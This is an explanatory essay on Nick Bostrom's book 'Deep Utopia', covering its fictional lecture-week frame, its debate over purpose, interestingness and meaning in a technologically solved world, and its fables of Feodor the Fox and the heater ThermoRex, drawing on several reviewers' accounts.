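# The Lecture-Week Story in Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia: Students, Handouts and Fables

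## What happens during the lecture week, and what problem do the lectures pose?

*Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*, a 2024 book by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what people would live for if machines could do everything better than they can. Bostrom is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about how an artificial intelligence more capable than any human might go wrong. *Deep Utopia* assumes instead that people have built such an AI safely, govern it well and live off the wealth it produces, and that their remaining problem is knowing what to do with themselves.

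Ideapress published the book on 27 March 2024, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia*, although Brian Clegg (2024), in his review *Deep Utopia*, noted that only the Kindle edition seemed to be on sale until May. The book is more than 500 pages long and hard to classify. It presents its philosophy as a week of lectures by an invented, older Bostrom, set within a story, with animal fables assigned as homework. Its awards reflect this mix of genres, with one for "Fiction: Intrigue" and two for cross-genre nonfiction, according to Bostrom (2024) on his page for *Deep Utopia*.

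### Lectures, gatecrashers and homework

The philosopher Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review, *Deep Utopia*, gives the clearest account of how the parts fit together. The frame story, which contains all the other parts, follows three friends, Tessius, Firafix and Kelvin, who gatecrash the lectures and like to wind down afterwards at the public baths. Many of the chapters open and close with the friends discussing what they have just heard and read.

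Reviewers differ somewhat on who these people are. Rhett Morgan, in Kirkus Reviews' interview-based article *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia*, calls them students, names two of them "Tessisus" and "Fairfax", and has them talking at a hot spring. The spellings look like slips, since Kirkus Reviews' own review of the book, Clegg, and Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* all use Tessius and Firafix. Alexander says he has no idea what the names mean. One reader on Goodreads' *Deep Utopia* page wondered whether the three were human.

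The lecturer is a fictional Bostrom, older and more curmudgeonly than the author. "I turned out to be a somewhat ridiculous character," Bostrom told Morgan. Clegg compares him to the actors in the television comedy *Extras*, who play vain versions of themselves. Students interrupt him with questions, and he gives some of them a heavy-handed put-down. In one passage quoted on Goodreads, he explains that a little knowledge can stop a civilisation where both ignorance and real understanding would have let it pass. He imagines a bottle labelled "dihydrogen monoxide", which is water. A thirsty infant who can't read the label drinks it, and so does a chemist who understands it, but a half-educated person is frightened by the name and goes thirsty. He adds that many of those present will join the half-educated when they get their degrees.

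Some of the interruptions also raise philosophical objections. As Alexander points out, Bostrom the author often plays devil's advocate through a student.

The lectures come with two easily confused kinds of written material. The first is the handouts, technical notes that the lecturer distributes in the hall and that look like side boxes on the page. Hammerton describes a five-page handout, with footnotes, on whether an AI could edit a brain to install knowledge and skills without any study. Jacob Williams, in a Goodreads review, quotes a complication from the book's discussion of this subject. To work out which connections in a brain to change, the AI might want to simulate the results of different edits, but a good enough simulation of a mind might itself be conscious, or have preferences that matter morally. In that case, the AI would have to plan the edit without the simulations that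 would help it most.

Between lectures, the students are supposed to read assigned literature. It includes Feodor the Fox's letters to his uncle about trying to improve life in the forest, and the tale of ThermoRex, a room heater that inherits a fortune. The fox letters are therefore homework rather than a handout, though their subject is sometimes technical. The Spectator Australia's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) also mentions a poetry slam.

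Readers' estimates of how much of the book is fiction differ. Alexander puts the fox story at about 50 pages, scattered through the volume, which would be roughly a tenth of it. Another reader estimates that the woodland tales make up about a quarter. The gap is too wide to be due to rounding, though both figures seem to be only impressions. Clegg, who skipped much of the fox correspondence to avoid falling asleep, gives no estimate.

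### The problem of utopia

The fictional Bostrom calls his subject "the problem of utopia", the problem people will face once they have solved all the others. In a passage that Clegg quotes, he argues that the purpose of technology is to let people accomplish more with less effort. If we extrapolate that tendency to its end, "we can accomplish everything with no effort."

A solved world is one in which technology and good government have removed every practical problem. Bostrom calls the technical half of this technological maturity. Page 62, as quoted by Williams, defines it as having capabilities that give "a level of control over nature that is close to the maximum" anyone could ever achieve. The definition deliberately leaves open which machines would exist. It also allows that no technology can provide some things, such as faster-than-light travel or a first prize for everybody.

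Earlier utopias stopped well short of this, and the lectures rank utopias by how far they go. Daniel S. Smith lists the types in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. The first are utopias of governance and culture, in which people have much the same resources as now but run society better, along feminist or Marxist lines, for instance. Next is a post-scarcity utopia, which has plenty for everyone as long as people work to make use of it. In a post-work utopia, nobody has to work. In a post-instrumental utopia, nobody has to do anything as a means to something else, not even brush their teeth. The last is the "plastic" utopia, where people can reshape themselves as easily as their surroundings.

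The central distinction in the lectures is between the post-work rung and the post-instrumental one. Shallow redundancy means the end of paid human work, and it comes about through ordinary economics. If a firm can rent a robot that does everything an employee does for less than the employee's wage, wages have to fall to compete, and if the robots get cheap enough, people leave the labour market altogether. An accountant in that world loses the job and whatever sense of purpose it gave, but can still learn the piano or run a marathon, and there is still a point in doing so. Nobody needs to be poor, because income can come from capital and land instead. The blog Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) highlights Bostrom's reminder that retired people and children already live without jobs, and that nobody thinks of this as a failure.

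Deep redundancy also removes the reasons to train for a marathon. People go to the gym today partly to be fit, and no one else can do the exercise for them. Hammerton gives the book's example of nanobots, microscopic machines that condition the body while its owner sleeps. Using a treadmill would then achieve nothing that a night's sleep would not. By the same reasoning, people could lose their reasons to study, shop and even bring up children. The fictional Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as "relatively superficial" compared with this.

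In a technologically mature world, people who felt useless could remove the feeling, because they would have autopotency, the power to change their own bodies, minds and feelings at will. A bored man could switch off his boredom, much as he might now take an aspirin for a headache. This would not quite solve the problem because, as Alexander points out, people in a solved world might be full of joy and a sense of meaning, and those feelings might be mistaken. Most of the week is spent on whether that matters and what could give a life purpose regardless.

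The lecturer gives two reasons for caring about this now. The first, he says, is that civilisation seems to be nearing a point at which it will have to choose what kind of future it wants, and it would be better to have thought about the choice beforehand. The second is that deep utopia could work like a particle accelerator. Physicists learn what matter is made of by putting it under extreme conditions, and a world without practical needs might show in the same way what human values are made of. This second reason holds even if the solved world is unlikely. Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, thinks it is unlikely, and finds it hard to care much what people like himself would do in a future populated by far more capable creatures.

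### Monday to Saturday

Each chapter is named after a day of the week, from Monday to Saturday. The first lecture sets out the question of what would give life meaning in a solved world and what people would do all day. University deans introduce the speaker at preposterous length, according to Morgan, and the organisers mismanage the series throughout.

They have also sold the name of the hall. In Alexander's account, it begins as the Philip Morris Auditorium, after the cigarette maker, then becomes the Exxon Auditorium and finally the Enron Auditorium, after the energy trader that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Morgan mentions only the first two sponsors. Ginevra Davis's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, in Arena Magazine, places the Saturday lecture in a newly opened "FTX Theatre", named after the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022. Alexander wondered whether the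 renamed auditorium was a veiled reference to FTX, which would be odd if the book names FTX outright. These accounts differ, so the exact sequence is uncertain.

The early lectures deal with whether humanity could get to utopia. One puzzle is why people still work so much. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour working week, but it has not. The usual assumption is that money matters less the more of it one has, so rich people should eventually prefer free time. On pages 9 and 10 the lecturer suggests how technology could break that pattern. If a million dollars bought five extra years of healthy life, and three million bought five more, even the very rich would have a reason to keep working.

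Population is a harder obstacle. Thomas Malthus, the English economist, argued that population tends to grow until there is only just enough food. The fictional Bostrom thinks this will happen in the very long run unless the whole world controls its population, and that settling other planets would not prevent it. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation spreading in every direction fills at most a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Between the civilisation's tenth and twentieth centuries, that volume would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every century would grow about a thousandfold.

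The lecturer adds a gloomier twist, which Williams quotes. In his example, people die if their luck ever drops below some minimum. To live long enough to have children, they must be fairly well off most of the time, so the average life is pleasant. Then somebody invents the granary. Surpluses from good years cover the bad ones, more people survive, and the population grows until the typical year is much closer to the minimum, so the average life is worse than before the invention. He suggests this could be one reason early farmers lived worse than the hunter-gatherers before them.

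Other obstacles have more to do with judgement. A technology might be safe even though the experiment needed to prove it looked too dangerous to run. One Goodreads reader gives the example of a physics experiment that seems to risk destroying the universe but would show, if run, that there was never any risk. There are also physical limits, though generous ones. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support around 10^43 human lives in biological bodies, or 10^58 if people ran as simulations on computers. The blogger at Bayesian Investor complains that Bostrom raises the Malthusian problem and then leaves readers unable to tell how painful the trade-offs would be. That seems fair. Bostrom mostly assumes that the problem has been solved, because he is more interested in what comes after.

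The same blogger thinks Tuesday and Wednesday contain the book's most valuable ideas and suggests reading just those two chapters. Hammerton places the discussion of life after paid work on Wednesday. The lecturer's answer is a leisure culture, in which schools would prepare children to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation instead of preparing them for employment. He supports it with historical cases of people who lived without having to work. Going by Williams's page references, he also names deep redundancy in this passage, so the week's main problem becomes fully clear only on the third day.

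Reviewers mention that a fire alarm goes off and that, on another occasion, the lights go out, but they don't say on which days. On Friday, to avoid a misunderstanding, the lecturer explains that he has said little about suffering because his theme is utopia. In real decisions about the future, he says, preventing extreme suffering should count for as much as anything else, and possibly more.

Saturday's lecture is about the meaning of life. According to Davis, the audience grows until it spills out of the door, and then a dean cancels the talk before the speaker can give his answer. A review that Hanson quotes places this on page 427 and describes it as an abrupt "oops, out of time". The friends then go to a party and later go home.

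## How do the lectures and conversations stage the debate over purpose, interestingness and fulfilment?

The lecturer breaks the problem of utopia into several values that deep redundancy might damage, including purpose, interestingness and fulfilment. He seldom settles on an answer. He suggests something people could do with their lives, finds that somebody might want more, and tries again. Alexander reads these suggestions as a series of solutions for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. A person who objects only to permanent drugged bliss can spend utopia reading the great books. Someone who also wants the possibility of failure will need sport, and someone who wants to be useful to other people is harder to satisfy.

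According to Kirkus Reviews, the friends' discussions after each lecture let the real Bostrom criticise his own ideas from several perspectives. Reviewers seldom record which student or friend makes which objection, but they raise many objections of their own.

### Purpose

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom describes a purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over a period of time and draws on a person's various abilities. At technological maturity, he says, an AI could nearly always get the same result without that effort. He compares practical needs, such as earning the rent, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts in shape, and wonders whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs".

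The lecturer applies this argument to things people do outside work. Nanobots and brain editing would make exercise and study unnecessary. Shopping would be unnecessary too, since an AI that knew a customer's tastes better than the customer did would make better choices. Williams doubts that any model could predict a person's preferences perfectly without running something close to a full simulation of that person's brain. He may be right, but the AI would only have to choose better than the shopper to make shopping pointless.

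Parenting is a harder case. A robot parent could give a child all the love and support it needed, and would make fewer of the mistakes that leave psychological damage. Davis, who reviewed the book for Arena Magazine, points out that if the child is better off with the machine, every instance of what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" does the child some harm. Parenting also wouldn't fill a life that lasted for centuries.

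In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Johnathan Bi (2025) bet that most people would still refuse to hand the job over completely. Bostrom largely agreed, and called relationships one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive. He said that if a robot surrogate replaced a parent and nobody ever noticed, something would still have gone wrong, because a different person would be playing the part, and people who care about truth in their relationships would count that as a loss. He also thought customers might still want human priests, prostitutes and politicians, however good the machines were.

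This argument is a reason to keep the relationships people already have. It is less clear whether it applies to a child raised by robots from birth, who has no earlier bond to betray. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that AI companions might become better friends than many humans. He understood why people recoil from the idea but wasn't sure whether the reaction reflected a real value or just the way older generations grew up.

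#### Five rings, and a game of golf

The lecturer sets up what he calls a "five-ringed defense" against deep redundancy. James, a Goodreads reader, lists the rings in his notes as hedonic valence, experience texture, autotelic activity, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement. Hedonic valence is pleasure, which Bostrom thinks people dismiss too quickly. He says it is dull to discuss but may matter more than anything else. Experience texture gives the pleasure content, such as the beauty of a painting or the understanding of a truth. Autotelic activity is activity people value for its own sake.

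Artificial purpose gives people something to aim at. In Bostrom's example, golfers have no need to get a ball into 18 holes, and if they did, they could carry it round and drop it in. They adopt the goal along with a rule that excludes this shortcut. Utopians could do the same with any goal, as long as reaching it unaided was part of the goal. Alexander points out that climbers could already take a helicopter to the top of Everest, and that this doesn't spoil the climb because everyone knows it would be cheating.

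Alexander doubts that sport would survive so easily. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict exactly what a lifter would lift in two years from his genes and training plan, the contest would be decided by who missed the fewest sessions. In a world where people chose their own bodies, it would be hard even to define an unfair advantage. He prefers the idea, which Bostrom mentions but doesn't develop, of zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. That would restore the danger, but somebody would have to decide whether to rescue a climber who changed his mind after falling.

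#### The Everest pledge

Golf will not satisfy people who want to make a difference to someone else, so Bostrom offers them a more elaborate arrangement. In Alexander's version, person A pledges to be sad unless person B climbs Everest. If A can't be sad naturally, A can use technology to ensure it. B cares about A, so B now has a reason to climb. No machine can climb in B's place, because A's happiness depends on B making the climb. A benefits too, by making a difference to B.

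James describes a more alarming case, in which your friend arranges to be dropped into a pool of lava unless you prove a theorem without AI help by a deadline. Davis calls the general idea the "gift of purpose".

Bostrom thinks a purpose like this is real. A golfer has only the goal he made up and can drop it when he gets bored, whereas B can't give up on Everest without letting A down. But Bostrom also admits that the bare case of A and B is "a bit hokey", and Alexander calls it "a little gimmicky". James classes the lava pledge as an artificial purpose, although Bostrom, on the podcast, uses the case of A and B to show how people could have purposes less artificial than golf.

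Both descriptions are partly right. B's reason to climb is genuine, but A manufactured the need. A has also brought the risk of misery back into a world that had eliminated it, and could presumably use autopotency to remove it again. B might fairly suggest that A do so. The pledge gives B a purpose only as long as A refuses or has arranged to be unable to comply.

#### Rituals and the dead

Bostrom puts more weight on subtler versions, which he thinks are already common. They form the fifth ring, sociocultural entanglement. A community may want to keep up a tradition that requires its members to take part. If robots performed the rites instead, the tradition would lapse, however good the performance. Greenberg's example is a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple could be disappointed that their friend had put no thought into it. The Independent mentions caring for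 a loved one and making a gift by hand to express a feeling.

Religion may be the clearest case of something people must do themselves. As Alexander notes, nobody can send a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur. An atheist might honour the dead instead. If a hard-working grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can grant her wish.

Alexander sees a problem with the religious examples, because a civilisation that clever might work out which religion, if any, is true. If the answer were atheism, the rituals would lose their basis, and if it were one particular faith, going to church might feel like doing one's taxes. The grandmother example has less of this problem, because her wish doesn't depend on any theology. Fulfilling it is only modestly useful, though, and Alexander concedes that utopians might never directly affect the lives of many living people, but adds that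 most people don't now.

Bostrom hopes more broadly that utopians would notice what he calls quiet values. He compares these to stars, which are there in the daytime but can't be seen because the sun is too bright. Pain and injustice are now so urgent, he suggests, that they keep people from noticing finer reasons for acting, such as loyalty to one's ancestors or the beauty of a well-shaped life. With the urgent problems gone, people could give these reasons more weight. James half accepts this, but asks whether "wasted motion is still just wasted motion". His question is a good one, because the comparison with stars helps only if the values were there all along, and people who had lost their other purposes would have a strong motive to imagine values that didn't exist.

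The blogger Bayesian Investor has a different complaint, which is that Bostrom only briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. The blogger finds this a stronger argument than the main ones. If people can learn to live well without a purpose, they may not need the replacements for it that the lecturer works so hard to find.

### Interestingness

The lecturer distinguishes boredom, a feeling that autopotency could abolish, from boringness, a fact about a life that would remain. The lecturer's example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his mind to delight in turning table legs on a lathe. His delight hasn't faded even with a warehouse full of them, so he isn't at all bored, but his life is extremely boring.

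In a passage that another Goodreads reader copied out, the lecturer says boredom has some value as a "prod to push us away from boringness". A person who removed it might end up like Peer in his workshop without noticing. But technology could replace the prod. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom imagines an "exoskin" of invisible sensors that would pull a hand off a hot plate without causing pain. James describes a similar substitute for boredom as a warning light that would signal when life had become dull, without making anyone suffer.

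To build such a light, its builder would need to know what makes a life interesting. Variety is one candidate, but the amount of variety depends on how closely one looks. James gives the example of a diverse planet copied across the whole universe. Anyone living there would find plenty of variety, but the universe would repeat one thing over and over. The same goes for time, since a varied day becomes monotonous if it repeats for a thousand years.

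Discovery is another candidate, but whether discoveries would run out depends on how strictly one defines them. On the loosest standard, a discovery is anything a person didn't know before, and one could make discoveries forever by counting to ever higher numbers. A stricter standard might require that nobody had known it before, that it was useful or that it unified large areas of science. On the strictest, the discoverer must also be pursuing some outside goal by the most direct route, without prolonging the search. Discoveries of that kind would run out. James finds it implausible that a good life needs them, because many people have never made one and plainly live worthwhile lives.

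#### The xylophone and the tea

If interestingness comes from learning things that are new and large compared with what one already knows, life may be at its best in infancy. The lecturer "dolefully" concedes that his lectures probably can't match the toy xylophone his students got when they turned one. He hopes their greater sophistication is some compensation, even if they now progress more slowly in percentage terms. He also suspects that people miss childhood for other reasons, because they had loving protectors, could play all day, and didn't yet know about bills, hospitals and the deaths of parents. If that is what they miss, a slower rate of discovery needn't make utopia sad.

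Enjoyment may be easier to renew than discovery. The lecturer allows that someone might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on one's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as a cup drunk a century earlier. This charming passage shifts the subject from interest to enjoyment. Bostrom writes of the tea's "enjoyment value", so he has shown that a long life could stay pleasant, as Peer's already was, but he leaves open whether it could stay interesting.

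He has two better answers. One is that people could change themselves. Alexander reports that they might learn to make finer and finer distinctions, so that there would always be more to appreciate in a work of art. The *New Book Summary* on the site To Summarise says that autopotency could increase the capacity to find things interesting or beautiful. Peer raised his enthusiasm without changing the table legs, so this differs from what he did only if the improved person is noticing something that is really there.

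The other answer is that a civilisation that can't grow any further can still change. The lecturer compares it to a "living kaleidoscope", which keeps producing new patterns under fixed rules. The patterns all look alike from far enough away, but someone close to them would see inexhaustible novelty.

So how interesting utopia seems depends on the scale at which we judge it. Hardly anybody there could add interest to the cosmos as a whole, but the same is true of people today, and an afternoon can still be interesting to the people living it. *New Book Summary* also highlights Bostrom's warning against confusing a good life with a good story, since a war makes a gripping plot but few readers would want to live through one.

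Bostrom returned to the subject when he spoke to Bi in 2025. He said that people who live for a very long time may not want to learn the answers to all the great questions at once, and that "ignorance might become a scarce commodity". They might save some questions for special occasions, he suggested, like the last few bottles of a good vintage of champagne.

The suggestion relies on a fairly loose standard of discovery. If an AI already knows the answer, the person who takes up the question learns something new only to himself, and he has deliberately chosen a slower way to learn it. Under a strict standard, either fact would disqualify him. The lectures don't specify how strict the standard should be, and these pages mainly convinced Bayesian Investor that he was confused about which kind of interestingness he valued.

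### Fulfilment and meaning

Fulfilment concerns how fully people use their lives. Lives approach it insofar as they "fill their natural allotment of years with vigorous activity", according to a sentence from the book quoted by a Goodreads reader. James sums it up as deploying one's potential and thinks the prospects are good. Activity can be vigorous without being necessary, so climbing a mountain on foot counts fully even if nanobots could have carried the climber up. People with enhanced minds and bodies would also have more potential to use.

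They might have too much. It's hard to say how many years would be natural for someone who didn't have to age. And if abilities can keep growing, a person who had used all of hers at 80 might be using only a small part of them at 800. A reviewer whom Hanson quotes asks, "Can fulfillment get full?" James's notes raise a related difficulty about identity. A person who enhances herself too fast may turn into someone else, so she would have to balance wanting greater powers against wanting to be the one who uses them.

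People seem to want more than vigorous activity, since Sisyphus has plenty of that. In the Greek myth he must push a boulder up a hill for ever, and it always rolls back down. Seth Benzell, another Goodreads reviewer, says the book presents several variations of the story and invites readers to consider which would give Sisyphus's life meaning. James ran into the same problem with his own plans for utopia, which were to play video games and build giant solar collectors around stars with his friends. An AI could build the collectors, so he would be doing it only for the activity and the company. He was willing to accept that, but pushing a boulder with his friends for ever appealed to him much less.

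#### Metz's missing ingredient

The Spectator says that Bostrom examines the meaning of life mostly by reviewing *Meaning in Life*, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. Metz is an objectivist, meaning he thinks people can be wrong about whether their lives have meaning. This gives the lecturer a harder test, because if meaning were only a feeling, people with autopotency could give themselves that feeling and there would be nothing left to discuss.

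Hammerton explains that, for Metz, a crucial part of a meaningful life is an orientation towards the good that produces something of value. A doctor who cures patients has this. In a solved world, a person might care about health just as much, but AI would already have cured everyone, so their caring would produce nothing. On Metz's theory, redundant people therefore lack part of what makes a life meaningful, however happy or virtuous they are.

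Bostrom accepts that this follows from the theory, but questions whether meaning needs the ingredient. People can also be oriented towards the good by loving and appreciating it where they find it. Utopia would contain far more good to appreciate, and would give them more time and better minds to do so. He asks why that isn't enough.

He then offers his own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". According to a reader on Goodreads, the theory says that a purpose is the meaning of someone's life if and only if it is encompassing for that person, the person has strong reason to embrace it, and the reason comes from outside the person's "mundane existence". Golf could take up a man's whole life and so be encompassing, but if he plays only because he enjoys it, his reason lies inside his everyday life and the third condition fails. A nun's devotion to God could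 meet all three conditions if she does have strong reason for it.

None of the conditions requires the person to be better than a machine at anything, or to produce any good, so utopians could still have meaningful lives under the theory. Loving the good might be a purpose in the required sense, and, like the fast on Yom Kippur, it is something nobody else can do for you. But the theory doesn't guarantee that anyone has such a purpose. It also ties meaning to the individual, which fits the lecturer's remark that asking someone for the meaning of life is like asking them to recommend a shoe size.

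Hammerton thinks the theory deserves consideration, but objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom gives readers who prefer Metz's view no decisive reason to switch.

His other objection applies more widely. Bostrom suggests that the beauty and pleasure of utopian lives might make up for any lack of meaning, but he never says how to weigh one against the other. Enough pleasure will outweigh any loss of meaning if the two simply add up, but not if a good life needs some minimum of meaning. Williams, who leans towards the view that only pleasure matters, suspects that the search for objective meaning is somewhat futile. James is not a pure hedonist, but he thinks a person would have to care a great deal about some very strict values to be worse off in utopia. Someone who did care that much could accept nearly everything in the lectures and still reject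 utopia.

Bostrom's defence is that he wasn't trying to settle the matter. He told Clearer Thinking that the book doesn't consist of a thesis and an argument for it. He hopes it will give some concepts and a generous, playful frame of mind to people who may one day have to choose a future. The dialogue form suits that aim, because a student can raise an objection, the lecturer can half answer it, and the friends can continue discussing it afterwards. Readers of an ordinary treatise would expect the author to say which side was right. The lecturer isn't patient with everyone, and Benzell enjoyed his dismissal of a person who brought up global warming as a fundamental obstacle to utopia.

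The dean stops the final lecture, so the lecturer never has to give a verdict on the meaning of life. The students complain that the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery".

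## What do the tales of Feodor the Fox and ThermoRex argue?

The lecturer never gets to deliver his answer, but Bostrom may have put part of one in the readings the students are assigned during the week. Hammerton describes these as standalone literary pieces, often allegorical, that Bostrom wrote for the book, but he doesn't say what they are allegories of. Bostrom didn't say either when he spoke to Kirkus Reviews, though he talked freely about the book's humour. Readers have had to interpret the tales themselves, and they have done much better with ThermoRex, the story about a heater, than with Feodor the Fox.

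### The fox and the pig

Feodor is a young fox who can't bear how much the animals around him suffer. He writes about it to his Uncle Pasternaught in letters that are erudite, even though his society hasn't yet invented farming. He wants to make the world better but doesn't know how, so he seeks out Pignolius, a pig with a reputation for wisdom.

A summary of *Deep Utopia* on the reading app Readsome describes their first conversation, though it is heavily condensed and may not keep the book's wording. Pignolius, who is enjoying a mud bath, objects that if anyone could fix the world, some earlier generation would have done it already. He adds that animals that spend their energy on doing good usually lose out to animals that concentrate on surviving, so the wish to improve the world tends to die out.

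The first objection resembles the joke about the economist who won't pick up a $20 note from the pavement because somebody would already have taken a real one. The second is an argument from natural selection. Suppose one fox gives a tenth of its food to strangers and another keeps everything. After a hard winter, the selfish fox will probably have more surviving cubs, and if cubs take after their parents, each generation will contain fewer generous foxes.

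These objections weaken each other. If selection keeps removing the animals that would like to fix the world, few can ever have tried, so their failure is poor evidence that nobody could succeed. Pignolius gives way anyway, and he and Feodor agree to pool their resources and look for more knowledge. This seems sensible. Earlier generations may have failed because they knew too little, and an animal that learns to find more food helps itself as well as others, so it needn't lose out to selfish rivals.

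The two become mentor and pupil, recruit other animals, run experiments and move tentatively towards agriculture. According to Davis in Arena Magazine, they decide to abolish all suffering in the forest, and fail. In his *Book review*, Alexander says that the animals devise an interesting scheme but "never really get anywhere". Neither reviewer explains the scheme or what goes wrong with it, though the meaning of the tale may depend on this. Davis does mention that one accomplice concludes that his moral duty is to impregnate as many fertile females as possible.

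#### What the fox might be for

Alexander could find only "the vaguest of connections" between this story and the lectures. He half expected a final twist in which the lectures turned out to take place ten billion years in the future, inside a simulation the woodland animals had built. One Goodreads reader loved the fable and was sure it was full of symbolism and perhaps wordplay, but admitted that he had missed almost all of it.

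Bostrom may have wanted to contrast the animals, who have many problems and find a purpose at once, with the utopians, who have no problems and struggle to find one, though none of these reviewers proposes this reading. Feodor's project easily meets Bostrom's definition of a purpose, and no machine will do it for him. Pignolius the pig starts out closer to the utopians, comfortable and in need of nothing, but he agrees to help. Bostrom may be teasing John Stuart Mill, the 19th-century philosopher who wrote that it was better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig.

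The contrast is there but explains too little of the plot. A story about a hungry fox looking for dinner would have shown it without experiments or farming. On this reading, Feodor's purpose also depends on the suffering he wants to end, so if he succeeded completely, he would leave later foxes with the problem the lecturer is trying to solve.

The tale can also be read as showing how hard it is to start improving a world at all. Two Goodreads readers hint at this reading. One describes the fox and the pig as "trying to thwart malthus", and the other, Benzell, calls Feodor an "EA-Fox". EA is effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. The label suits Feodor because he responds to suffering by collecting data.

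The reference to Malthus may explain why Feodor's project fails, although this is an inference from the lectures and the reviewers don't report it. According to Readsome's summary, peace can leave people worse off, like the granary in the early lectures. If fewer people die in fights, the population grows until chronic poverty kills them instead. Likewise, if the foxes in a forest stopped eating rabbits, there would soon be more rabbits than the grass could feed, and they would die of hunger instead. Farming would help only until the animals had multiplied again.

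It would also explain the amorous accomplice. Davis doesn't give his reasoning, but he could have got it from Pignolius. If good animals die out because they leave too few offspring, a good animal ought to leave more. The argument is suspiciously convenient for him, and acting on it would add animals to a forest that can't feed the ones it has.

Bostrom probably means some of this literally, as a story about animals. In a footnote quoted on Goodreads, he imagines an advanced civilisation that comes to Earth and wants to preserve humanity in its natural splendour, complete with psychopathic killers and death squads. He calls this attitude "appallingly callous", and he aims the footnote at people who feel the same way about predators in the wild. Elsewhere in the book, he suggests that a rich altruist might keep working to pay for, for example, hospital rooms for wild animals.

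The second interpretation fits the known plot better and may explain why Alexander found the connection so faint. The fox letters continue through the volume, so for much of the book the students are reading about how to reach utopia, a problem their lecturer set aside early in the week.

The letters may also be hard to get through. Clegg called them "deeply tedious", a criticism of the writing more than the ideas. The Spectator Australia's reviewer was kinder, describing them as "*Watership Down* with bonus existentialism", after Richard Adams's novel about rabbits looking for a new home. The reviewer guessed that Bostrom meant them as a *trou normand*, the glass of brandy French diners drink between courses to revive their appetite.

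### The heater that inherited a fortune

"The Exaltation of ThermoRex" begins with the will of Heißerhof, a somewhat misanthropic industrialist who has left his whole fortune to a foundation for the benefit of a portable electric room heater. He had often said that the heater did more for his welfare and comfort than any human companion. In the opening lines, which Williams quotes from page 366, he is his country's leading industrialist. Alexander makes him the richest man in the world and puts the bequest at hundreds of billions of dollars.

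The trustees have to spend this money on a cheap appliance that doesn't want anything. They connect it to an AI, which gives it something like a mind. ThermoRex learns to speak and becomes an international celebrity. In time it becomes superintelligent and perhaps divine, although it chooses not to interfere in human affairs.

#### What is good for a heater?

Philosophers commonly divide theories of welfare into three kinds, which hold that a life goes well through pleasure, satisfied desires, or goods that benefit people whether or not they want them. It is unclear from the reviews whether the trustees discuss these theories, but applying them to the heater shows why the trustees' job is difficult.

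If only pleasure counts, the trustees can't benefit an ordinary heater, even by gold-plating it or hiring a guard for it, because it feels nothing. They would first have to make it conscious. The job may then be quite easy, since they could build its mind to be blissfully happy and leave it plugged in. This is the permanent drugged bliss that many people object to in the lectures, but a hedonist would have to say that the trustees had done well.

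But the trustees might not have benefited the heater itself. If a man left money to his teapot, and his trustees put a kitten in it and looked after the kitten well, they wouldn't have benefited the teapot. Likewise, the mind attached to ThermoRex may be a new creature living in the heater. This difficulty arises on any theory of welfare, and the trustees can avoid it only if the heater and the thinking ThermoRex are the same individual.

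On a desire theory of well-being, the trustees can't help the heater before it has a mind, because it has no real desires for them to satisfy. We might loosely say that a heater with a thermostat wants the room to be 20 degrees, since it switches on when the room falls below that temperature and off when the room is warm enough. But in that sense a mousetrap wants mice, and few people think we have a duty to supply them.

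After the upgrade they have the opposite problem, because they can choose what the heater will want. They could make it long for a room at 20 degrees and satisfy it completely for the price of the electricity. They could also make it want to understand the universe, which would cost far more to satisfy and might end in disappointment. Under the theory, satisfying a desire is good for whoever has it, but that doesn't determine which desires to create.

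One reply is that the trustees should do what the heater would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. The Goodreads reader James compares the story to a "CEV of a sheep" problem, and thinks it is an even stronger version. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Applying this to a sheep would mean imagining one clever enough to have views on its own future, and that might no longer be the same animal. The heater, unlike the sheep, doesn't even have likes and dislikes to extrapolate, so a wiser version of it would want whatever the designers put in.

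The third kind of theory gives the trustees the most to do. Some of its defenders think that a thing does well when it is a good example of its kind. On that view, the trustees could benefit even a mindless heater by cleaning its filter and keeping it in a room that needs warming, which would use very little of the fortune. But most lists of objective goods include knowledge, friendship and achievement, which a heater can have only once it can think. Those lists would give the trustees a reason to educate ThermoRex and keep raising its intelligence, much as they do in the story, though few lists would include celebrity. Human beings wrote the lists, however, and may have left out whatever is good for a heater, if anything is.

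#### The heater's objection

At the end of the tale, a character whom Alexander takes to be speaking for the author asks a hypothetical question. Suppose ThermoRex, when it had only just begun to think, had asked the trustees to disconnect the AI so that it could remain a room heater. Should they have agreed?

The case for agreeing is that the heater can say what it wants for the first time, and the trustees could hardly claim to be acting for its benefit if they ignored the only request it had made. But if they grant the request, nobody will be left to enjoy the result. A plain heater also can't regret the decision or ask them to reconnect it.

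ThermoRex's builders could object, correctly, that it wants to be disconnected only because of how they built it, and that with a slightly different design it would have asked for more intelligence. But people also get their desires from genes and parents they didn't choose, and we don't usually ignore people's wishes for that reason.

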